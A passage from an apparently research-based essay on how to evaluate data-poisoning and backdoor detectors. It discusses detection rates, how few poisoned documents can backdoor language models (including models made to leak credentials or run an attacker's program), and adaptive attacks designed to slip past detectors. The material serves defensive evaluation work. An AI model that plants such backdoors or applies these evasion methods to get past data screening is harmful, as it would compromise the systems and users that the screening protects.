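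In the Blend tests on CIFAR-10, the two detectors left almost the same number of poisoned pictures, so that number can't explain the gap in ASR. Averaging doesn't explain it either. Frequency left 14 poisoned pictures in every run. The TPR of Spectral Signatures had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so at least one of its three runs must have left 18 or more. Yet the means and standard deviations of the ASRs show that every model trained after Spectral Signatures had an ASR of at most about 11%, while every model trained after Frequency had one of at least about 27%.

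The attack's success probably depends on which poisoned pictures a detector misses. Spectral Signatures tends to miss pictures in which the network represents the trigger weakly, and a new model may learn least from those. Frequency doesn't rely on what a network has learned, so the pictures it misses may teach the backdoor as well as any others. Qi and colleagues didn't test this. An evaluator could test it by leaving 14 randomly chosen poisoned pictures in the dataset and comparing the resulting ASR with the ASR from the 14 that Frequency missed.

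Averaging can mislead for the ASR, as it did for SentiNet's detection rate against SIG. After STRIP cleaned up ISSBA, the three new models had a mean ASR of 33.8%, which suggests partial success, and a standard deviation of about 46 points. A spread that large means one model had an ASR of roughly 87% and the other two had ASRs of at most about 14%.

### Why the count can matter more than the share

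If a detector finds a given share of the poison, the number of poisoned samples left is

$$S = (1-\text{TPR})\cdot \pi \cdot n$$

where $\pi$ is the poison rate and $n$ the size of the training set. For a fixed poison rate and TPR, a training set a hundred times larger keeps a hundred times as many poisoned samples. This would be harmless if the attacker needed a constant share of the data, because the share left is the same. It is dangerous if the attacker needs a constant number.

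The main evidence for a constant number of poisoned samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a training budget, and also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

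The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 held-out texts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

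The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The result hardly changed, although the share differed by a factor of more than 20.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, this time with a trigger that switched its output from English to German. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general model into an assistant. In that test, the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference.

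The "near-constant" finding is fairly coarse, however. The main experiment tested only three poison counts, so the smallest sufficient number could lie anywhere between 100 and 250, and could vary within that range between models. Model size and data size also mostly grew together, so a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples may have offset the dilution by clean text. The runs on half and double the usual data separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range. The backdoors were also simple, and those planted in pretraining did not survive later training in the researchers' own tests.

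Suppose all the same that 100 documents are harmless and several hundred are not, and that an attacker has poisoned 0.1% of the tokens with documents of the average length in these experiments, 1,680 tokens. A detector with a TPR of 99% then gives very different results for the smallest and largest models:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
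| Poisoned documents planted | about 7,140 | about 155,000 |
| Left at a TPR of 99% | 71 | about 1,550 |
| TPR needed to leave only 100 | 98.6% | 99.94% |

At the same TPR and poison rate, a detector probably protects the small model but not the large one. This assumes that the documents it misses are as effective as the ones it catches, which the Blend results give reason to doubt. If an attacker plants only 250 documents, a TPR of 60% would leave 100 at either size, but the detector has to find poison that is far rarer in the larger set.

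In a later study, *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to leak a user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No backdoor reached the 90% ASR they required to count it as installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up nearly half of the data. Grouping the runs by poisoned share showed no steady trend. These results support the constant-number claim that the count matters, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. They also show that 250 is not a universal threshold, since this more complicated behaviour took at least three times as many examples.

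Clean data did affect whether the model leaked credentials without the trigger, which it often did when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Of 36 installed backdoors with at least as much clean as poisoned data, 31 fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests, compared with 7 of 27 with more poisoned than clean data. A detector that discards many clean samples and few poisoned ones could in principle leave the poisoned ones in the majority, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

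Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, and the backdoor made the agent download and run the attacker's program. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. By that generous measure, the ASR was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The largest still produced some successes at a poison rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

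Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive later training on clean data, and that the same poison can do more harm in a larger model. A fixed limit on how many poisoned samples may remain after screening would then be too lenient for a developer who screens data with a small model and trains a large one.

It is much less clear whether the constant-number rule applies to images. On ImageNet, Qi and colleagues' Confusion Training caught 99.5% of the BadNets poison, which left about 65 of 13,000 poisoned pictures. A new model trained on the cleaned data had an ASR of 0%, as did ViT-B/16, a network more than ten times larger. But on CIFAR-10, 52 Adap-Patch pictures were enough for an ASR of 98.5%. The attacks and the pictures differ too much for this to settle the question, and Qi and colleagues did not measure how few BadNets pictures would suffice on unfiltered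 ImageNet. Still, these results are a reason to measure the ASR directly instead of applying a number from language models.

### Attacks that never took hold

Poisoning can also fail without a detector. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned the training data of a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that adapts a large language model to a new task. The adapter was trained to label prompts as harmless or as injection attacks, which try to override a system's instructions. Lelle copied some injection attacks from the training set, put a reference to an internet standard in front of each copy as the trigger, labeled the copies "benign", and added them to the 546 original examples.

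With five poisoned examples, none of the 60 injection attacks in the test set got past the adapter when they carried the trigger. One got past with ten examples, the same number as for an adapter trained on clean data, and all 60 got past with 25. As the number of poisoned examples increased from 15 to 24, the mean ASR over three seeds rose from 31% to 94%, but results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points at 22 examples. Lelle attributes this variation to which examples received the trigger, but the seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

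Lelle's detector tests a finished adapter by putting 21 different phrases in front of known injection attacks and checking whether any phrase makes the adapter accept unusually many of them. The adapter with five poisoned examples in its training data scored the same as a clean one. Lelle counts this as a correct result, which it is for a model-level detector, because there was no backdoor to find. But a detector that searches the training set would have five false negatives if it missed those examples. Five poisoned examples were also enough to produce an attack success rate of 58% when Lelle trained an adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion.

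An evaluation of a sample-level detector should therefore include failed attacks in its detection rates but exclude them from its count of attacks stopped. If it counts them as stopped, a detector that does nothing gets credit for every attack that didn't work anyway. To identify the failed attacks, the evaluator has to train a model on each poisoned dataset without removing anything, and report its ASR next to the ASR after cleaning. This comparison also shows which attacks were weak before cleaning. On GTSRB, Spectral Signatures reduced the ASR of Adap-Patch to 10.2%, well under the 20% mark, but the attack had worked on only 53.4% of triggered pictures before cleaning.

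Leaving weak attacks out of the suite, as Yang and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve the problem, because a setting that works on average can fail in a particular run. Using one combination of poisoned and clean examples, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models that differed only in random seed, and the ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The training errors were almost identical, so the difference wasn't visible in the training record. The evaluator should decide whether the attack took hold in each run, using a threshold fixed before looking at the detector's results. A backdoor that works 23% of the time falls far short of Pallakonda and colleagues' 90% mark, but it may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, so the evaluator should put such runs in a separate group.

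Testing a model too early can also make a successful attack look like a failure. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack success rate (ASR) was low straight after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. After the first stage of clean fine-tuning, the ASR was 92.0% for the largest model.

Even a strong attack can disappear for reasons that have little to do with the detector. Without a defence, ISSBA had an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 in all three of Qi and colleagues' runs. SentiNet found at most about 17% of the poison in any run, but the retrained models had a mean ASR of 34.7% with a standard deviation of 55.7 points, which is only possible if one model had an ASR of about 99% and the other two had ASRs of 5% or less. Over 800 poisoned images remained in the training set each time, so chance in the training is a more likely cause than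 SentiNet's flags. A second control, retraining after removing the same number of samples at random, would help to check this. If the ASR falls just as far, the drop should not be credited to the detector.

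## Why must some test attacks be designed against the detector?

Retraining shows whether a detector stopped the attacks the evaluator chose, but not whether it would stop an attacker who knew about the detector and changed the attack to get past it. For example, a detector that flags every picture containing a yellow square would catch all the poison in the stop-sign attack in *BadNets*, and the retrained model would have no backdoor. But an attacker who had read about the detector would use a blue square to avoid being flagged.

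Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the detector it has to get past an adaptive attack. The case for including such attacks in a suite rests on three premises:

1. Attackers can read about detectors. Researchers publish how their methods work and often release the code, as Qi and colleagues did for Confusion Training.
2. Each detector relies on a signal, some measurable difference between poisoned and clean samples. STRIP, for example, relies on predictions that stay certain when it blends pictures.
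3. A test attack chosen without regard to that signal shows only whether this particular attack happens to produce it. It doesn't show whether an attacker could remove the signal and still have a working backdoor.

A suite without adaptive attacks can't distinguish a detector whose signal no attacker can avoid from one whose signal happens to appear in the attacks published so far, because both could score 100%.

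Some signals may be unavoidable. Qi and colleagues argue that a backdoor can only succeed if a model can learn it from the poisoned samples, and Confusion Training flags samples that a model can still learn after it has lost the ability to classify ordinary pictures. If they are right, an attacker can't remove the signal without also removing the backdoor. Testing this requires attacks designed to remove the signal while keeping the backdoor.

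The same argument appears in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to fool an already trained model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that researchers developed existing attacks, and chose their settings, against existing defences, so these attacks may well fail against a new defence even when other attacks would succeed. The paper calls tests with non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient. They are necessary for poisoning detectors too, because some attackers will use BadNets, and a detector that misses it is of little use.

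*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack more strictly, as one built after the defender has settled every detail of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the threat model lets the attacker alter 1% of the training set, an attacker who has studied the detector's code may still alter only 1%. If researchers repair a detector after an attack gets past it, they need to design a new attack against the repaired version. The paper compares this new attack to a test set, which stops giving an independent result once somebody has used it to improve the model.

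### How much does the attacker know?

A researcher who attacks a detector has its code and settings, and often the victim's dataset. A real attacker may have much less, so adaptive tests could exaggerate the danger.

An attacker with no knowledge of the detector uses whatever works on an undefended model. One with partial knowledge may know the kind of signal the detector looks for, but not the exact rule, the threshold or the network that computes the scores. An attacker with full knowledge knows the detector's complete method and settings, and the victim's training procedure.

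Koh, Steinhardt and Liang go further in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) and give their attacker the clean training data and the test set. They concede that a real attacker might not have all this, but argue that a defence should hold even against one who does. A real attacker could plausibly have some of this knowledge. For example, someone who wants a fake-news filter to accept every article from a certain website has chosen the inputs that matter, and the defender doesn't know which they are.

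The developer usually can't find out how much an attacker knows about the detector, and partial knowledge can be enough to evade it. An attacker can also copy a published adaptive attack without understanding the detector.

A detector that fails against a fully informed attacker may still be useful against others. Its result against that attacker estimates how badly it can do, but gives little evidence of how often real attackers would do that well. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against adversarial examples, using adaptive attackers of different strengths who lack full access to the defence. Evaluators of poisoning detectors could likewise report results at more than one level of attacker knowledge.

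### Filters that look for anomalies

Koh and colleagues studied developers who remove unusual-looking samples before training. Their attacker wants general damage, so success means a higher error rate on ordinary test data. The adaptive attacker's problem is roughly

$$\max_{D_p}\; L\big(\hat\theta(D_c \cup D_p)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}_\beta$$

where $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ the poison, $\hat\theta$ the model that the developer trains on both, and $L$ that model's error on the test data. $\mathcal{F}_\beta$ contains every sample that the filter would accept. An attacker who ignores the filter solves the same problem without the condition on the right, and may then lose most of the poison to the filter.

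The researchers tested five filters that each discarded the most anomalous 5% of every class. The attacker could add poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, so a suite of only those attacks would have made the filters look effective.

Koh and colleagues then designed three attacks to evade the filters. On a set of Enron emails, the attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, or from about 30 to about 250 mistakes on 1,035 test emails. The attacker needed to add only about 124 poisoned emails to the 4,137 clean training emails. On IMDB film reviews, the error rate of a classifier that separates positive from negative reviews rose from 12% to 29%. The researchers ran each of the five filters separately and counted an attack as successful only if it did significant damage against all of them.

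One filter relies on poisoned samples lying far from their nearest neighbours, another on a model fitting them badly, and a third on their departing from the patterns that most of the data share. All three learn what is normal from a training set that already contains the poison, so poisoned samples can make one another look normal. The other two filters measure distance from the class centres, which a small amount of poison can hardly move. They rely on harmful samples lying far from those centres, but samples within the permitted distance still did a lot of damage.

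Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors suit independent errors, such as faulty measurements, whereas an attacker can coordinate the poison. Their experiments used linear classifiers, which are much simpler than the neural networks in most backdoor research. The filters were also fully automatic. The tests represented each email as a list of word counts, and a person might notice that no sensible message could contain the words in a poisoned one.

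### Detectors that look for latent separation

Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE rely on a network representing poisoned and clean samples differently. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether a backdoor has to cause this difference.

Several earlier attacks had avoided this separation, but their designers assumed that the attacker controls the victim's training, which is outside the usual threat model. TaCT, the source-specific attack by Tang and colleagues, needs control only of the data, but the separation remained clearly visible when the victim trained on randomly varied versions of the pictures, as is standard practice.

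Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch also require the attacker to control only the data. They violate the assumption that the trigger dominates the network's representation of a picture. The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned pictures and ResNet-20, a small network. The middle columns give the share of the poison that each detector found. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

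| Attack | ASR without defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Blend | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0 | 0 | 96.4 | 5.7 |
| CL | 93.6 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 1.6 |
| Dynamic | 97.5 | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 | 7.7 |
| ISSBA | 95.3 | 63.5 | 0 | 91.8 | 100 | 1.0 |
| TaCT | 96.5 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 |
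| Adap-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.8 |

Without the last two rows, SPECTRE would look almost perfect. It found at least 96.4% of the poison from each of the first six attacks, and none of those backdoors worked on more than 8% of triggered pictures after retraining. But the two adaptive attacks kept most of their strength. Including them changed the verdict less for the other detectors, each of which had already done badly against at least one older attack.

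SPECTRE's detection rate of zero against Adap-Patch probably has the same cause as its zeros on the road signs. Its false positive rates in these tests imply that it discarded about 225 pictures, all from one class. Discarding that many at random from the target class would have caught about 4% of the poison, so SPECTRE most likely searched the wrong class. The attack may have hidden which class it targeted as well as the individual poisoned samples within that class.

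Evading the detectors made the attacks less effective. Adap-Blend worked on 76.5% of triggered pictures, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary Blend attack. When Qi and colleagues suppressed the separation between poisoned and clean pictures more strongly, the attack's success fell as low as 56.5%. Both adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect when the number of poisoned pictures rose from 150 to 1,000. Even with 150, Qi and colleagues could find some separation by using their knowledge of which pictures were poisoned, so a better detector might still find it.

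### When an adaptive attack becomes an ordinary one

An attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular detector. TaCT was meant to defeat Activation Clustering. In the table above, Activation Clustering found a third of TaCT's poison, but SPECTRE found all of it. Adap-Patch defeated SPECTRE in the same experiments, but SentiNet, which doesn't need latent separation, later caught most of Adap-Patch's poison.

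Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend target latent separation, which Confusion Training doesn't use to score samples. Qi and colleagues describe Confusion Training as robust to adaptive attacks because it caught about 96% of the poison from both, but neither attack was designed against it. For Confusion Training, Adap-Blend is a difficult ordinary attack, and the result is no better evidence than the BadNets result of how the detector would perform against an attacker who has studied it.

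A published attack can also stop being adaptive against the detectors it was designed to evade. In the latent-separability study, Qi and colleagues encouraged other researchers to test against Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, and both became standard in later suites. In the later Confusion Training comparison, SPECTRE caught 90.2% of the Adap-Blend poison on CIFAR-10, up from 6.9%, and 77.8% of the Adap-Patch poison, up from zero.

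The conditions changed, but the attacks stayed much the same. The later comparison used ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many parameters as the earlier ResNet-20, and Qi and colleagues show that Adap-Blend leaves a much clearer separation in the larger network. SPECTRE also searched half the classes instead of one. An attacker who knew about these changes could have adjusted the attack, but nobody did so for the comparison. The 90.2% is therefore a fair result for SPECTRE against a fixed version of Adap-Blend. Under the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a new adaptive test would have started from the new network and search rule.

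Such attacks still belong in a suite because real attackers can copy them. A table that labels them "adaptive" should list the detector and version their designers targeted.

### How Confusion Training did against its own designers

Qi and colleagues also looked for attacks that might defeat Confusion Training by violating its assumption that a model can learn the trigger separately from normal features.

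One possibility is a backdoor that depends on what the picture shows. They used an attack whose trigger changes the answer from each class to the next, so the model has to recognise the original class before it can give the attacker's answer. Another is a backdoor without an artificial pattern, and for this they chose an attack triggered by rotating the picture.

Confusion Training detected 86.6% and 83.6% of the poisoned pictures in these two attacks, which were outside the main comparison. Each attack poisoned 500 pictures, or 1% of CIFAR-10. The detector missed 67 and 82 of them, but those didn't sustain a strong backdoor, since the retrained models had attack success rates of 5.7% and 7.2%.

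Qi and colleagues chose the attacks based on the detector's assumption, as an adaptive test requires. But both attacks already existed, and they don't report adjusting either one to get past Confusion Training. They also don't report how well the attacks worked without a defence, so it is unclear how much of the low ASR is due to the detector. Confusion Training still caught most of the poison, so neither attack removed the signal the detector uses. The signal may be hard to remove, or these two attacks may simply not have been designed to remove it.

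Both detection rates are lower than any in the main comparison, so even off-the-shelf attacks seem to have weakened the signal. This gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. Qi and colleagues describe Confusion Training as an empirical defence without a guarantee, and they expect that their analysis may lead others to stronger attacks.

### When the adaptive attack fails

If an adaptive attack gets past a detector and the backdoor still works, the detector has a weakness. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the detector may have withstood it or the attacker may have weakened it too much while trying to hide it. This second problem occurred in half of the tests in a study of poisoned language models.

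*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a model-level detector, which checks finished language models. It looks for poisoning that makes a model insert certain content, such as a person's name, whenever it performs one kind of task, such as writing a short verse, without any trigger phrase. The detector compares the suspect model with the base model it was made from and picks out the tasks on which the two differ most. For each of these tasks, it looks for wording that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's responses and in none of the base model's. The researchers count an attack as successful if the planted content appears in at least 60% of responses to the target task.

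On 108 models based on Llama, the second stage detected 49 of the 53 successful attacks when the researchers specified which task to check. It relies on the planted content recurring in the same words. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained 12 more models with attacks designed to remove that repetition. The detector still recognised 7 of them, including the only 2 in which the attack succeeded. The attacks on the other 5 no longer met the researchers' standard for success.

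Four of the ten failures can't be attributed to the adaptation, because they came from two settings, each tried in two versions, where the original attack was already too weak. Of the eight models that started from a successful attack, six fell below 60%. One of the other two was only slightly above that threshold, with its most frequent new wording appearing in 58 of 90 responses when the threshold was 54.

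Sun and colleagues decline to claim that their detector resists this kind of attacker. Ten failed attacks can't show whether the detector would have missed a successful one. The attacker also had only partial knowledge of the detector, because the researchers designed the attacks before settling its rules and threshold.

An earlier test supports their caution. The attacker knew only that repetition helps the detector. The attack still worked in two of the three models the researchers trained, and one of those two escaped detection. In that model, the most frequent planted wording had fallen from 92% of responses to 42%. More knowledge of the detector thus didn't guarantee a better attack, although the planted content in the model that escaped was a year, while the later tests used only names, which have few natural alternatives. An evaluator who tests only the best-informed attacker could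 miss a weakness that a simpler attack would reveal.

### How hard did the researchers try?

Even an attack that works and targets the right signal can fail if its designers stop developing it too early. In the latent-separability study, Qi and colleagues tested Adap-Blend with each of its two main components removed in turn. When one was missing, SPECTRE found 67.3% of the poison, and the ASR after retraining was only 9.1%. When the other was missing, the figures were 28.0% and 32.5%. With both in place, they were 6.9% and 69.0%.

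If the researchers had stopped at the first of these versions, they could have reported that SPECTRE withstood an adaptive attack. Simply using fewer poisoned pictures would have misled them too. When they ran the ordinary Blend attack with only 50 poisoned pictures, SPECTRE still found 84.0% of them.

Research on adversarial examples suggests that such false reassurance is common. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences that had recently appeared at three leading machine-learning conferences (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). The defences' designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen. These defences protect finished models from altered inputs, so the result doesn't estimate how many poisoning detectors would fail. But it shows that an adaptive test by a defence's own designers can be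 much too weak, and the tests of Confusion Training and Localize-and-Detect may be too weak for the same reason.

No single strategy would have been enough against all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that researchers can't automate adaptive attacks. If so, evaluators have to study each new detector and work out what its decisions depend on, because adding a standard "adaptive" attack to every suite won't be enough.

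A later paper, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), qualifies that conclusion. It describes a tool, A³, that builds an attack for each defence out of techniques from earlier adaptive attacks. On 24 defences, its attacks were at least about as strong as those of AutoAttack, the leading tool at the time, which runs the same set of attacks against every defence. For ten of them, A³ found between 3.0% and 50.8% more inputs that fooled the model. An automated search can therefore do part of the attack design, but a defence that relies on something new might need a technique that isn't yet in A³'s collection.

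Searching for poisoning attacks is also likely to be slower than searching for adversarial examples. A researcher can test an adversarial example by running a finished model, but has to train a model on poisoned data to see the poison's effect. Koh and colleagues found the exact version of their problem intractable, even for linear classifiers, and had to develop faster approximations. With large neural networks, a research team may manage only a few attempts, and if they all fail, the detector's designers learn little about what a more persistent attacker could do.

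## Why does the same detector score differently from one paper to the next?

Two research teams can run what looks like the same test and get very different results. When Qi and colleagues ran Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures caught about 1% of the poison and Activation Clustering caught none. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates of 85.9% and 91.7%, respectively, for the same detectors, attack and dataset.

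RPP is Lin and colleagues' own detector. It adds random noise to a picture and flags the picture if the model's predicted probabilities hardly change. Lin and colleagues also ran twelve older methods for comparison, four of which appear in the next table too. Each cell gives the TPR and FPR against Adap-Patch in percent.

| Detector | Qi and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 1.1 / 4.5 | 85.9 / 6.7 |
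| Activation Clustering | 0 / 2.8 | 91.7 / 6.6 |
| STRIP | 0.5 / 10.4 | 88.8 / 19.6 |
| Confusion Training | 96.0 / 2.8 | 84.0 / 4.3 |

In the left column, only Confusion Training appears to be any use against this attack, but in the right column it has the lowest detection rate of the four. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the three runs behind each figure on the left differed by a few points at most. Lin and colleagues also averaged several runs, though they don't report the spread.

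### What could explain the gap

Both tests used CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes. The networks were two versions of ResNet-18 that differ mainly in the order of operations inside each block. That difference probably can't account for a gap of 85 points. It is much smaller than the difference between ResNet-20 and ResNet-18, which may have helped SPECTRE in its later test.

Data augmentation, or training on randomly varied versions of the pictures, could contribute to the differences. Lin and colleagues cropped and flipped their pictures at random. According to Qi and colleagues, augmentation tends to increase the separation between poisoned and clean samples in the model's latent representations, which would help Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering. It would not obviously help STRIP, which uses only the model's predictions.

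The poison rate is harder to compare. Qi and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the training set, or 150 pictures. Lin and colleagues don't give the rate for this comparison. They say only that every attack worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs. The rate matters because, in earlier tests, Adap-Patch became much easier to detect when the attacker poisoned more pictures.

The false positive rate (FPR) gives some indication of the poison rate, because Spectral Signatures discards 1.5 times as many samples as the attacker poisoned. An FPR of 6.7% implies about 240 poisoned pictures (a poison rate of 0.5%) if Lin and colleagues applied this rule to each of the ten classes, or about 4,700 (9.5%) if they applied it once to the whole dataset. Their description of the rule fits either reading.

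Thresholds may differ too, since STRIP's false positive rate is almost twice as high in the newer test. Activation Clustering comes with three rules for deciding whether a cluster is suspicious, and Lin and colleagues don't name the one they used. They say they used official code where it was available, with the settings its designers recommended. Qi and colleagues describe much the same approach, so two teams can follow the original sources and still run different versions of the same detector.

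A difference in the attack would better explain than any of this why three detectors that work in different ways all improved so much. Without its correctly labelled cover samples, Adap-Patch would be much closer to BadNets. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the detectors performed almost the same on the two attacks. On BadNets, Spectral Signatures caught 93.1% of the poison, Activation Clustering 97.8% and STRIP 98.5%. Their formal definition of a backdoor attack gives every triggered picture the target label, which rules out cover samples, but the definition is general and doesn't establish how they ran Adap-Patch.

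Some detection rates fell in the newer tests, so easier tests can't be the whole explanation. Activation Clustering caught 94.8% of the WaNet poison for Qi and colleagues but 23.1% for Lin and colleagues, and STRIP's detection rate against Trojan fell from 100% to 33.1%. At least two differences must therefore be affecting the scores, and the published descriptions aren't enough to identify them.

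### More poison can be easier or harder to find

A single setting, such as the poison rate, can change a detector's score considerably. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) tested model-level detectors at the lowest poison rates that still produced a working backdoor. Two of these detectors, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, try to reconstruct the trigger from a finished model. Their designers had reported that, with 5% of the training data poisoned, UNICORN recognised 95% of models with a BadNets backdoor and BTI-DBF recognised 100%. At a poison rate of 0.1%, Yang, Miller and Kesidis measured 54% for UNICORN and 72% for BTI-DBF.

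Settings other than the poison rate could also explain this drop, because the higher figures come from the original papers, which may have used different ones. Yang, Miller and Kesidis count a detection as correct only if the detector identifies the attacker's target class, and they average over ten models with five random starts each.

BTI-DBF's score also depends heavily on a threshold. The original version flagged every model as compromised, including the clean ones, so Yang, Miller and Kesidis added a threshold to its decision rule. With a lenient threshold, it detected 72% of the BadNets models but still flagged every clean CIFAR-10 model. With a strict threshold on the same models, it cleared 40% of the clean ones but detected only 12% of the backdoored ones. Neither result shows a useful detector. UNICORN's 54% is similarly weak, since it raised a false alarm on 48% of the clean models.

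In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) found that detection got worse at high poison rates, although the results above might suggest that it improves steadily as the attacker adds poison. He put a small white square on CIFAR-10 pictures, gave them the target label, and trained a compact network five times at each poison rate. In the table, the poisoned share of the target class and the last column are calculated from his set-up.

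| Poison rate | Poisoned share of target class | ASR | Activation Clustering, TPR | Spectral Signatures, AUROC | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.78 |

At 10% poison, Activation Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 pictures in any of the five runs, although the backdoor worked almost every time. The likely reason is a safeguard in Tamang's software, which flags the smaller cluster in a class only if it holds at most 35% of the class. If the attacker poisons a fraction $p$ of the dataset and the target class originally made up a fraction $q$, the poisoned share of the target class is

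$$\frac{p}{q+p}$$

Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the data. At 5% poison, the poisoned share is 33%, just under the limit, but at 10% it is 50%, and the safeguard blocks the flag. If the clusters match the poisoned and clean samples, the detector would go from catching nearly everything to catching nothing at a poison rate of about 5.4%. Tamang did not inspect the clusters, so he presents this explanation as plausible but unconfirmed.

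The same poison rate caused no such problem on a set of chest X-rays with only two classes. The target class there was larger before poisoning, so at a 10% poison rate, poisoned images made up only 28% of it, and Activation Clustering caught 99.5% of them. A reader could have predicted both results from the poisoned share of the target class, but not from the poison rate alone.

Tamang doesn't explain why Spectral Signatures declines, but his scoring method accounts for part of it. To compare classes, he replaces each sample's score with its rank within its class. Every class then has the same spread of ranks, whether or not it contains poison. If half of the target class is poisoned, even a perfect detector spreads the poisoned samples over the top half of the ranks, which they share with the top half of every clean class. The last column shows the resulting upper limits on AUROC. On the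 X-rays, the limits are 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three poison rates, and the measured values were 0.986, 0.940 and 0.894. The detector had apparently separated poisoned from clean samples almost perfectly each time, and the AUROC fell because of the ranking.

On CIFAR-10 at 10% poison, the AUROC is well below even that limit, probably because the method relies on distance from the class average. When poisoned samples make up 9% of the class, the poisoned group is about ten times as far from the average as the clean group is. At 33%, it is only twice as far. At 50%, the two groups are equally far from the average, so the score can't separate them.

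### Class sizes

CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class, but few datasets outside research do. Lin and colleagues removed pictures from nine of the ten classes and had the attacker target the class they left at full size. Halving the nine classes was enough to reduce the detection rate of Spectral Signatures against Adap-Patch from 85.9% to 11.7%, and that of Activation Clustering from 91.7% to 20.7%. Changing the class sizes therefore shifted their results nearly as much as the Spectral Signatures results differ between the two papers.

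Class size may not be the only thing that changed. The smaller dataset has 27,500 images, so a fixed poison rate would mean about half as many poisoned ones. The FPR of Spectral Signatures also fell, from 6.7% to 2.8%, so it discarded a smaller share of the data. Some of the drop in its detection rate may come from discarding less.

When the imbalance is more extreme, a detector's score can change drastically with the size of the largest class. On handwritten digits, Lin and colleagues tested SCALE-UP, which multiplies a picture's pixel values and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the others, SCALE-UP caught all the BadNets poison but also flagged 84.3% of the clean pictures. At 200 times, it caught 0.1% of the poison and flagged 0.2% of the clean pictures. A paper that reported only the TPR could therefore give this detector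 100% or 0.1%, depending on which dataset it used.

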